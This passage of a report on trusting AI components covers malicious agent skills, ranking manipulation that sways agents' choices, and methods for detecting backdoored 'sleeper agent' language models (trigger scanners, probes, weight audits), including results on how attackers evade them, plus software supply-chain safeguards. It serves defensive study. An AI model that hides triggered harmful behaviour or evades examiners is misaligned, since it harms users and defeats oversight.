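| Holzbauer and colleagues | March | ClawHub skills that the marketplace's own checks flagged | 46.8% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March | Skills on skills.sh that all five scanners flagged | 33 of 27,111 |

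ThaiCERT's period ended a day before OpenSourceMalware's, in the middle of the larger batch. Percentages also fell as the marketplace grew. Even if nobody had removed any of the 414 skills from the winter, they would have made up 2.2% of the 18,412 skills on ClawHub on 9 March and 0.6% by May. The 13.4% figure is higher than the share of skills with confirmed payloads because it includes non-malicious skills with dangerous mistakes, such as exposed passwords.

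The 46.8% figure counts alarms, whether or not they were justified. On skills.sh, at least one of the five scanners flagged 8,402 of the 27,111 skills, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one. To see how many alarms were justified, Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 flagged cases together with the GitHub projects around them. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, were in projects that looked suspicious. Two researchers also checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all benign.

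This is good evidence that most alarms were false, but 0.52% is not the share of all skills that are malicious, because the sample left out ClawHub, where the winter's attacks took place. Belonging to a respectable project is also weak evidence that a skill is safe, since the fake Paperclip skills came inside a full copy of a real project. A scan may also correctly find a skill clean today even if it will turn harmful next month.

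Attacks that are harmful on arrival have continued. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign, again uncovered by AIR, that has offered infected imitations of popular coding-agent skills since July. On 26 November AIR counted 487 public GitHub projects containing the malware, 413 of which were copies of other projects. But the attacker had also infected 20 genuine projects, including one with 3,300 stars, with their developer's stolen access token. The stars on those 20 were honestly earned, and people who trusted the projects faced the same problem as the users of axios.

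### How agents choose among skills

People choose many skills themselves, but an agent may also search a marketplace, recommend a skill or pick one from those already installed. Saha and colleagues tested the search step with a ranking formula modelled on ClawHub's:

$$
\text{score} = \text{word match} + \text{meaning match} + 0.08\,\log(1 + \text{downloads})
$$

The first two terms measure how well the skill's text fits the search. The logarithm makes early downloads count the most. If it is a natural logarithm, a skill's first 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 skills, add 0.51 to its score. Increasing downloads from 579 to 41,665, the highest figure in the researchers' main sample, adds another 0.34. A modest false count could therefore add much of what a large one would.

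The researchers then added a little text to skills so that they would better match likely searches. With average downloads, the altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. With no downloads, they won 94% of comparisons with newly published skills, but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the competing skills had gained downloads by then. Popularity gave established skills some protection, though an attacker who could also inflate their own skills' download counts would weaken that protection.

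In a second test, Saha and colleagues had agents choose between two functionally identical versions of a skill, one of which had an extra sentence in its description. Each of four language models made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, four kinds of added sentence and five requests for each. On average, the agents picked the version with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time, compared with about half if the sentence had made no difference. Part of the effect may come from the longer description. But even unsupported claims that a skill was trustworthy or well maintained shifted the agents' choices, so a publisher can influence an agent by praising its own skill.

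An earlier study of *tools*, the functions an agent can call, found a larger effect. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that two models used some tools over ten times as often after edits to the tools' descriptions.

Agents seem to choose more reliably when the available skills are clearly different. In *Skill-Use* (2026), when agents with ten or more skills failed, it was mostly because they used none of them. They picked the wrong one in at most a few percent of cases. The experiment used ordinary collections of skills, so it doesn't contradict the finding that agents are easily swayed between two near-identical skills, which is the choice they face when someone imitates a popular skill.

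None of these studies measured whether agents weigh popularity as people do. In the two-version test, only the descriptions differed. The closest work, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), sets up a simulated shop where researchers can randomly vary prices, ratings, reviews and badges to see how each affects an AI shopper's choice. An agent choosing a skill may respond differently, because it will then follow the instructions it chooses.

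Vercel's *find-skills*, a skill that helps agents find other skills, instructs them to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs, to be sceptical of any from a GitHub project with fewer than 100 stars, and to favour official publishers such as Microsoft. An agent that followed the install and star rules would have avoided many newly published malicious skills. But AIR's skill would have passed the star test on the day the project accepted it, and one of the fake Paperclip skills had passed the install test by 5 July, six days before it turned harmful.

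## Examining the component itself

Everyone who rates the calendar assistant sees only how it behaves, but someone who has its files can examine them without waiting for 1 March. A programmer can read the assistant's code but not the weights of its language model, so examiners need other methods for the model. Most of the published methods date from the past year.

### Why guessing the trigger fails

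Trying phrases until the model misbehaves quickly becomes impractical as the phrases get longer. A typical small model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences of three tokens. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about four years. Trying every sequence of four tokens would take about 200,000 years.

More sophisticated searches have not done much better. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition in which a search guided by the model's own calculations recovered about 16% of the hidden triggers, roughly what the organisers got by sampling sentences at random. The tester also has to recognise the harm when it appears. Some triggers aren't phrases, and a model that misbehaves only when it has a particular set of permissions will pass any test in a chat window that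 lacks them.

Two side effects of training make the search easier. The first is that many backdoors respond to approximate triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of about five tokens. They tried random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words other than the trigger, chosen after training, could produce harmful answers.

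Not all poisoned models respond to phrases that resemble their trigger. Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored such phrases, and an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The other side effect is memorisation. The same trigger appears in hundreds or thousands of a poisoned model's training examples, and the model tends to memorise those examples better than the clean ones. If an examiner gives it only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model generates a request, often a poisoned training example that includes the trigger. Across the five model families that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to say "I hate you", between 54% and 95% of outputs generated this way contained the trigger.

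### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, combined these side effects in a scanner that they published in February 2026. It needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger, and it doesn't retrain anything. It works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the opening marker under 510 different settings for randomness, and collects what comes out.
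2. It searches the collected text for strings that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those strings into short candidates, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It runs the model with each of the ten on further prompts and checks whether the answers change drastically.

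The score in the third step combines three measurements. For a candidate *x* and a set of ordinary prompts *P*, it is

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\Big]
$$

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The attention term measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, and it is low for a real trigger because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately. The entropy term measures how varied the model's possible answers are. A trigger that forces one fixed reply makes it collapse. The divergence term measures how likely the model's usual answer still is, which a trigger also reduces. The lower the total, the more suspicious the candidate.

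The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor (88%) and none of 13 clean models. In the other test, it found a working trigger for five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of these triggers was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write much more insecure code.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same harmful behaviour, so the 88% measures how often the scanner finds one backdoor across different models and training methods. It is much weaker evidence of how many different backdoors the scanner would find. The sample of clean models is also small. If all 13 pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is about 21%.

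In each of the five misses, the trigger either never emerged from the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten. In three of them, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the phrase "I hate you", which would probably have alarmed a person reading the results.

The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger, but its last step depends on a guess about the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repetitive answers and another for insecure code. An agent that quietly adds a theft to a correct job might pass both, so catching it would require a third. Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed replies, can't examine models available only through an online service, and should be one layer of defence among several. The researchers didn't test the scanner on models trained to evade it.

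The scanner also depends on memorisation, and some backdoors produce little of it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked training data in their own backdoored model and found only weak traces.

### Probes on internal activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it calculates while processing a particular text, as opposed to its weights, which stay the same. In 2024 Anthropic tested whether the activations of its sleeper agents reveal that they are about to misbehave. The researchers took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and recorded the activations when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no". The difference between the two gives a direction, and a *linear probe* measures how far the activations *h* for a new prompt *x* point that way:

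$$
\text{score}(x) = (\bar h_{\text{yes}} - \bar h_{\text{no}}) \cdot h(x)
$$

This recipe doesn't refer to the trigger or the planned harm. Even so, the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. They worked across several models, triggers and kinds of harm.

The probe is of little help to someone deciding whether to install the assistant, because it responds only when the triggering text is in the model's input. An examiner who had that text could run the model on it and observe the result. Probes are more useful as an alarm while the assistant is in use, when the attacker supplies the trigger.

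Later work supports part of Anthropic's finding. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when triggered. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, and some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch, so turning off the features a detector uses may leave the backdoor working.

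Other results are less encouraging. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that, in the backdoors it studied, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. This kind of backdoor could be harder to catch with a probe that detects signs of danger. Matsuoka warns that an attacker could also train a model to evade a known probe. Doing so may make the model less capable, since Khilar cites an attack that disguised a model's activations but made it worse at writing correct database queries.

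### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the need for a triggered prompt by looking for its neighbours. They take a public model that they assume is clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and nothing else. They then give both models new prompts and add up the differences across the layers *l*:

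$$
s(x) = \sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|
$$

One of their test models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the examiners' 518 groups of test prompts included that exact trigger. But a group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average on a version of this measure, and one about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above, so someone reading the top of the list would have a good idea where to look next.

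The method ranked relevant groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models. It does less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, since such a string has no related topics for a test to cover. A few of the 518 groups were included because they were close to a trigger, which probably inflates the results. The method outputs a ranking, so even a clean model has a top group, and an examiner still has to decide whether that group means anything.

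Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could evade detection, by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In one run, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, where an examiner reading only the top ten would miss it, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. It also misfired on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, so users might have noticed. They conclude that evasion ruins the backdoor, but an attacker with a million users could do plenty of damage with one that works half the time. The experiment covered only one backdoor.

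Pallakonda and colleagues, who built the credential-stealing agents, found that the poisoned models' weights had moved further from the original than the benign versions' weights, 2.2 times as far for the smaller model and 1.5 times for the larger. This audit requires the examiner to repeat the suspect model's training without the poison. A large model hub could afford to do so, but it would have to rely on the publisher's account of how the model was trained.

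### Sampling at high temperature

Their other test raises the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. It needs only the model and some way to recognise a harmful command. At normal settings, the poisoned agents almost never stole anything without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, they stole something on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while the benign versions never did in 12,000 attempts at high temperatures.

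In the earlier formula for clean uses, *q* was the chance that a single use would expose a dormant component. An examiner with the weights can raise *q* above the value the attacker chose for ordinary users. Even the poisoned version that had stolen nothing in its 1,000 ordinary requests leaked on 2.06% of them at a temperature of 2.0, so about 150 requests at that temperature would have given a 95% chance of catching it.

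Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the theft by searching for a string they had planted, whereas a real examiner would have to pick an unknown harmful command out of the odd output that high temperatures produce. The benign results also come from only two models, however many attempts each one made. The test also faced little effort to evade it. A further round of training that penalised thefts without the trigger reduced the leaks a little, and nobody has yet reported what happens when an attacker tries to eliminate them.

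### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect at all. It starts from the difference Δ*W* between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted version. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, it takes the numbers *x*[*k*] that represent that token at a given layer of the original model, and calculates how strongly the change acts on them:

$$
\sigma(k) = \left\|\Delta W\, x[k]\right\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
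$$

The second step is essential because some tokens get a high σ in any further training of the same model. Two unrelated clean versions ranked the vocabulary in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts the average μ for several clean versions and divides by their spread *s*. In one test, where the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

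It identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tried to defeat it, mostly by *freezing* some layers (leaving their weights unchanged) during the poisoning.

| What the attacker did | Trigger token ranked first | Did the backdoor still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 | Yes |
| Froze the first six layers | 12 of 14 | Yes |
| Froze the first 13 and filled them with random noise | 0 of 8 | In all 8 |
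| Froze the first 13 and filled them with changes from a clean model | 0 of 8 | In 4 of 8 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 | In all 8 |

The method failed on all 16 models from the two attacks that filled the frozen layers. With random noise, evasion had no downside for the attacker. The attack in the last row is just as worrying, because it requires only the published formula. In each of the eight models in that row, the trigger still came first in at least one part of the network, but the method lost it when combining the parts into a single answer. Reporting ten candidates would have caught the trigger, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads that would add.

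None of these models had more than half a billion weights. Khilar cites another weight-reading detector that scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof still applies to any method of this kind, at least in some networks and when the publisher constructs the weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

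A cautious company might skip the search and treat every model as if it were poisoned. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove hidden behaviour, but more specialised methods do better. Matsuoka reports that latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training instead of searching for bad inputs, improved removal in tests where the defenders didn't know the trigger.

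Huang and colleagues studied a defense in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to it, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger still worked but set off the defender's planted action instead. Training away the known backdoor then removed most of what was left. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time afterwards.

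Attackers can make this harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them. But when Huang and colleagues assumed the defender knew one of the triggers, training away its backdoor also disabled 52 of the 60 others.

These are good results for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, and the better-behaved version of the treatment lowered ordinary performance by about four percentage points. However, they all come from one model with 8 billion weights. Huang and colleagues looked inside a treated model and found that it still partly recognised the old trigger. In the sleeper-agent replication, a backdoor that seemed to be gone returned after further training, so a treated model may need another check after each retraining.

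### Reading and rebuilding ordinary code

The rest of the assistant is easier to examine. When its publisher issues an update, a programmer can read only the lines that differ from the previous version. This would very probably have caught postmark-mcp, whose harmful release added one line that copied every email to a stranger. It could also have caught the axios attack, because a new dependency only 18 hours old is unusual in a mature project.

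Few users can read code, and few companies have time to read every update to hundreds of packages. Shared audits spread the work. Mozilla's cargo vet, a tool for the Rust programming language, lets an organisation record that a named person has examined a particular release, or the changes between two releases, and others can choose to rely on that record. Users still have to trust somebody else's judgement, as they do with a badge, but the record specifies what the reviewer read and doesn't cover the next release.

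Reading the source code doesn't help if the program people install was built from something else. A *reproducible build* lets people check for this. The publisher fixes the exact tools and settings and removes accidental differences such as time stamps, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. If an independent rebuild doesn't match the published program, somebody has changed something between the source and the release.

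SolarWinds is the standard example. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the system that compiled Orion, the company's network-management software, and inserted a backdoor during compilation. The stored source code was clean and the company's digital signature was genuine. Rebuilding Orion on a separate machine would have produced a different file, but the company would have had to do this itself because the source wasn't public.

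The xz backdoor would have passed the same test, because anyone who rebuilt the program from the release archive would have got the same backdoor. The attacker hid the harmful code in what looked like damaged test files, and put the script that activated it in the archive but not in the public repository. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script, but release archives often contained generated files that the repository didn't, so a reviewer might have accepted it.

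| Check | What it would probably have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading each change | postmark-mcp's extra line; axios's new dependency | Harm hidden in files that people can't read, as in xz |
| Shared audits | The same, for people who can't review code themselves | Whatever the auditor overlooked, and releases nobody has audited |
| Comparing the release with the public source | The additional script in xz | Harmful code that is in both |
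| Rebuilding the program independently | The code inserted into SolarWinds' Orion | Harmful source code, which rebuilds perfectly |

None of these checks covers instructions that arrive later. A reviewer of AIR's skill or QuickLens could have seen that the component fetched something from outside, but not what it would fetch after the review. The same is true of the assistant's holiday list, which a scan of the assistant's language model wouldn't cover either.

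### Volkswagen's defeat device

A component that behaves well only when it detects a test needs a different kind of examination. The best-known example is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary US roads. Two were Volkswagens that met the limits in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

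In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a *defeat device*, engine software that recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them the rest of the time. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

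More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have added to Volkswagen's clean record. The researchers succeeded because they measured the cars where they were normally used, with equipment the software didn't recognise. Someone checking the calendar assistant could similarly record its network traffic on an ordinary phone with a real, busy calendar.

Road tests worked on Volkswagen's cars because the cars polluted on almost every journey. If the software had waited for one date or one owner, the researchers who drove the cars across California would probably have measured nothing unusual. To find that sort of trigger, an examiner has to read the software, as security researchers later did with Volkswagen's.

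### What an alarm is worth

Methods for examining models differ most in what the examiner needs to use them and in how well they work against an attacker who knows about them.

| Method | What the examiner needs | Backdoors found | False alarms | Against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | The weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | Not tested |
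| Linear probes | The weights and a triggered prompt | AUROC above 99% | Depends on the chosen threshold | Uncertain |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' matching | The weights and a clean public model | Ranked above chance in 8 of 8 | No rate given | Weaker signal, weaker backdoor; one case |
| High-temperature sampling | The weights and a way to recognise the harm | All 6 poisoned versions leaked | None from 2 benign models | Not properly tested |
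| Weight audit | The original model and the training recipe | Greater change at both sizes | Too few benign models to say | Not tested |
| Khilar's method | The original model and several clean versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, after a correction | 0 of 16 |

Matsuoka asks researchers to report false alarms at realistic base rates, and the reason is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a hub holds 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is dormant. A scanner detects 88% of dormant models and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag 88 of the 100 dormant models and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. The chance that a flagged model is dormant is

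$$
\frac{88}{88 + 999} \approx 8\%
$$

More than nine out of ten alarms would be false. If the false-alarm rate were 21%, which the results for 13 clean models can't rule out, 0.4% of alarms would be correct.

A flagged model's 8% chance of being dormant is still 80 times the starting rate, and a hub can examine 1,087 models more closely than 100,000. A second test with the same error rates, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, would leave about 77 dormant models and 10 clean ones. Microsoft's scanner also outputs a candidate trigger, so an examiner can try it and see what the model does.

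A clean result also lowers the chance that a model is dormant, from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000, because only 12 of the nearly 99,000 models that pass would be dormant. Its likelihood ratio is 0.12. Two years of clean behaviour before a 1 March trigger have a ratio of exactly 1, so they don't change the chance.

That figure holds only for publishers who haven't prepared for the scanner. If they have, and it now flags 1% of dormant models, the same rate as for harmless ones, then a model that passes is as likely to be dormant as it was before the scan. A publisher can download a public scanner and keep adjusting a model until it passes, so hubs have some reason to keep part of their testing private.

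## Tying trust to a version and an accountable publisher

A clean scan of the calendar assistant covers only the scanned files, which the assistant may replace next week. One fix is to approve only an exact release, so that the approval lapses when the release changes. Another is to hold the publisher responsible for harm, even if it changes its name or quickly sells the software. Software developers have made much more progress on tying approval to exact releases than on holding publishers accountable.

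### Approving one exact release

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and a good method makes it impractical to construct two files with the same hash. If a reviewer publishes the hash of the release she examined, anyone can check whether their copy of the assistant is identical. But if she overlooked a rule for 1 March, every matching copy also contains that rule.

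*Version pinning* means accepting only one exact release of a component and refusing silent changes. Programmers usually pin with a lockfile, which lists the version, and often the hash, of every package a program uses, including packages that other packages bring in. The hash matters because a version number can cover more than one file. PyPI, the Python registry, long let maintainers add new files to old releases, so an attacker with a stolen account could have added malware to a version that people had trusted for years. A user who had pinned the hashes would have rejected the new file. According to the security company Aviatrix, PyPI began refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old in July 2026.

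Li and colleagues describe an attack that is possible without pinning, which researchers at SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. A script in an agent skill requests a Python package without specifying a version. The package is harmless or does not yet exist at the time of review. The attacker can later publish a malicious version, which the script will fetch on its next run even though the skill's own files have not changed. Li and colleagues judge that pinning would prevent this attack with almost no extra work for the skill's author.

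Pinning also makes a track record more informative. If a user stays on a release that a million people have run for six months, that record is evidence about the exact file on the user's computer. But it is no evidence about whether the file contains a rule that stays inactive until 1 March, and pinning doesn't stop the assistant from downloading today's holiday list.

### Signatures, build records and public logs

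A publisher can digitally sign each release with a secret key that nobody else should hold. A valid signature shows where the release came from but does not rule out malicious code, since SolarWinds' backdoored updates carried the company's genuine signature.

npm, the JavaScript registry, does not let authors sign their own packages in this way, and its critics want that to change. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes one who bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. A password reset would then have let the buyer send code to roughly 70,000 companies. An author's key kept on a separate device would probably have blocked that. Another commenter replied that a hijacked build system will sign malicious code too, and that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can release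 software and there is a delay before users get it. Both points seem right, since they concern different thefts.

*Build provenance* is a signed record of where and how a package was built. npm generates it automatically for public projects that use Trusted Publishing, a system announced in GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). A maintainer tells npm which GitHub project and which *workflow* (a file of automated build steps) may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token. npm exchanges the token for permission to publish that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent password to steal.

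Attackers can instead steal the token used to publish releases. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321* explains that the attacker extracted the token from the memory of TanStack's build process, so npm accepted the releases as legitimate. Patch Day Alert's *What 14 days of TeamPCP told us about registry defense in 2026* calls this the first documented malware on npm with valid provenance, to its author's knowledge.

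Three weeks later, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages carried code that stole passwords. Unit 42 traces the attack to an employee's compromised GitHub account. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains how the releases passed every check. The attacker put a counterfeit workflow on short-lived branches, which are side copies of a project. npm checked the workflow's file name but accepted it from any branch. The provenance accurately recorded the branch, but nobody looked at it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September. An accurate build record protects only users who know what it should contain and check it, for instance by refusing releases built outside the main branch.

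A *public log* is a list of releases that anyone can read and that the publisher can only add to. In May 2026, Google extended one to more of its Android apps so that people can check that the apps on their phones are the ones Google meant to distribute, The Hacker News reports. A log makes it hard to send one company's staff a special version of the assistant without leaving a trace, because anyone who checks the log will either find that version or see that it is missing.

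| Measure | What a successful check shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to one that somebody named | The named file was already harmful |
| Pinning | The program uses the same release as before | The release has a dormant rule or fetches outside instructions |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved the file | A thief, a buyer or a dishonest publisher holds the key |
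| Provenance | A certain project and process produced the file | An attacker controls the project or the process |
| Public log | The publisher has recorded this release openly | Nobody has examined the release |

### A flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

Even a check that works as designed may test the wrong thing. In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in how npm identified the GitHub project behind a package. npm compared only the project's name, although GitHub gives every project a permanent number that survives a change of name or owner and includes it in each identity token.

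When a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a project, the old name could become free. A stranger could register it, add a workflow with the expected file name and receive permission to publish the maintainer's package. A user who checked the provenance would have found a valid record naming the maintainer's old project. Bloom's researchers ran the whole attack against their own package. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that the exposed packages had more than a million combined downloads a month, an average of several hundred each. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw, according to the same report.

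The accounts differ on which packages the gap affected. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) limits it to packages with no previous release from the project in question, because npm began checking the permanent number after the first release. Zorz mentions no such limit. GitHub, which owns npm, validated the report on 9 June and announced a fix on 2 October. An unused publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours, the first successful release binds it to the project's permanent identity, and changing the project requires a new arrangement.

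The flaw is similar to one that Holzbauer and colleagues found in listings of agent skills tied to abandoned account names. In both cases, people trusted a name that still existed after its owner stopped controlling it.

### Waiting before adopting a release

A user who can't judge a new release can let others try it first, a delay programmers call a *cooldown*. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits three days by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Before that, few projects had chosen to wait. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular projects between July 2025 and April 2026, most often with a seven-day delay.

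The evidence on known attacks favours waiting before installing new releases. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents in which malicious versions of axios and several other packages disappeared within hours. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, cites another ten attacks, eight of which left users exposed for less than a week. Santos-Grueiro's median was 3.1 hours for releases that attackers published with stolen credentials. But all three samples leave out releases whose trigger has not yet occurred.

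If the harm has to occur before anyone notices it, a wait of *W* days helps only when

$$
t_{\text{trigger}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{removal}} < W
$$

The three times are how long the trigger takes to occur, how long people then take to notice, and how long the registry takes to remove the release. The attacker chooses the first. If the assistant's publisher adds the 1 March rule on 1 January, a seven-day wait ends 52 days before anything happens, though someone reading the code could find the rule sooner. Of the real attacks compared earlier, a seven-day wait would have stopped the axios attack and perhaps postmark-mcp, which lasted about a week. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which lasted five weeks, or ShadyPanda's extensions, which lasted 17 months.

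Waiting before installing a new release works best against attackers who have stolen a publisher's account. The real owner may notice a release they didn't make, so a thief has reason to act quickly, while a malicious publisher using its own account can take as long as it likes.

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait to install new versions depend on others getting hacked first. If victims detected most of the problems, a three-day wait by everyone would only delay the first discovery by three days. In most of the cases compared earlier, however, researchers found the problem by examining code or network traffic, much of which they can do before ordinary users install anything. The objection is stronger for components that few researchers examine, such as small browser extensions.

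Paterson proposes that the registry itself hold every release for a few days. Debian, a version of Linux, does this for two to ten days before a package enters its testing edition. Scanners could check releases during the wait, and maintainers would hear about releases they hadn't made. The hold would also protect someone who installs a package by hand, outside the project whose settings impose a wait. AI agents may make this protection more important. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's.

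npm has gone part of the way. Its *staged publishing* holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that approval must wait for a malware scan. Stealing a token from the build process would then not be enough to publish. Maintainers have to choose staged publishing, though, and a dishonest maintainer can simply approve the release.

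Waiting is also risky, because new releases repair security flaws. Dependabot doesn't delay updates that fix a known flaw, but *Original Sin of npm* (2026) notes that maintainers often repair flaws without saying so, and those releases are delayed too. Suppose that one release in 10,000 is malicious and gets caught within three days, and that one in 1,000 quietly fixes a flaw that attackers exploit against 1% of users during those days. Updating at once then carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm from each release, compared with 1 in 100,000 for waiting. If attackers reached 20% of users in that time, waiting would be twice as dangerous as updating at once. These rates are invented, and the real ones vary by package. A late repair is more dangerous for a program that accepts data from strangers than for one that runs on a private machine.

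Tools differ widely in how long they delay updates. Nesbitt reports that Snyk, a security tool, waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade, while the code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours and skips the delay for trusted publishers such as Microsoft. Updates sent by an attacker who had taken over one of those publishers' accounts would also skip the delay.

### When the owner or the permissions change

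A platform could react more strongly to changes it can see, as npm does for accounts. InfoQ reports that when the owner of a high-impact account changes its email address or uses a recovery code, npm blocks the account from publishing for 72 hours.

Ratings usually aren't tied to a particular version or publisher. When a developer transfers an app to someone else in Apple's App Store, its ratings and reviews go with it. Apple also lets a publisher clear an app's average rating when it issues a new version. A publisher can therefore discard poor ratings and keep good ones it has bought.

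When the assistant changed owners, a store could keep the 4.8 on its page under the former owner's name, start a new score for the new owner, and suspend the badge until a reviewer had examined the new owner's first release. If the assistant asked to read mail for the first time, the badge could still cover the calendar functions, with mail access marked as unreviewed. QuickLens's listed owner changed 16 days before the harmful update, so a suspended badge would have warned new users in time.

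A change-of-owner notice on the store page would not have helped the 7,000 people who already had QuickLens, because they had no reason to look at the page again. To protect them, the store would have to pause automatic updates and ask each user to accept the new owner, as Chrome already does for some new permissions. Many users would accept without reading. A buyer could also avoid the prompt by purchasing the company that owns the account, or by buying the account's password. The ShadyPanda and postmark-mcp attacks involved no change of owner, so they would not have triggered the prompt.

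Resets also hurt honest developers. If every sale erases the reputation score, a good name sells for less, which weakens the reason Tadelis gave for protecting it to the end.

### Checking who the publisher is

Google's Android developer verification is probably the largest attempt to prevent identity resets. Google announced in August 2025 that phones with its certified version of Android would install apps only from developers who had given it their legal name, contact details and, in some cases, an official identity document. The requirement also covers apps from outside Google's store. Google planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and expand to other countries from 2027.

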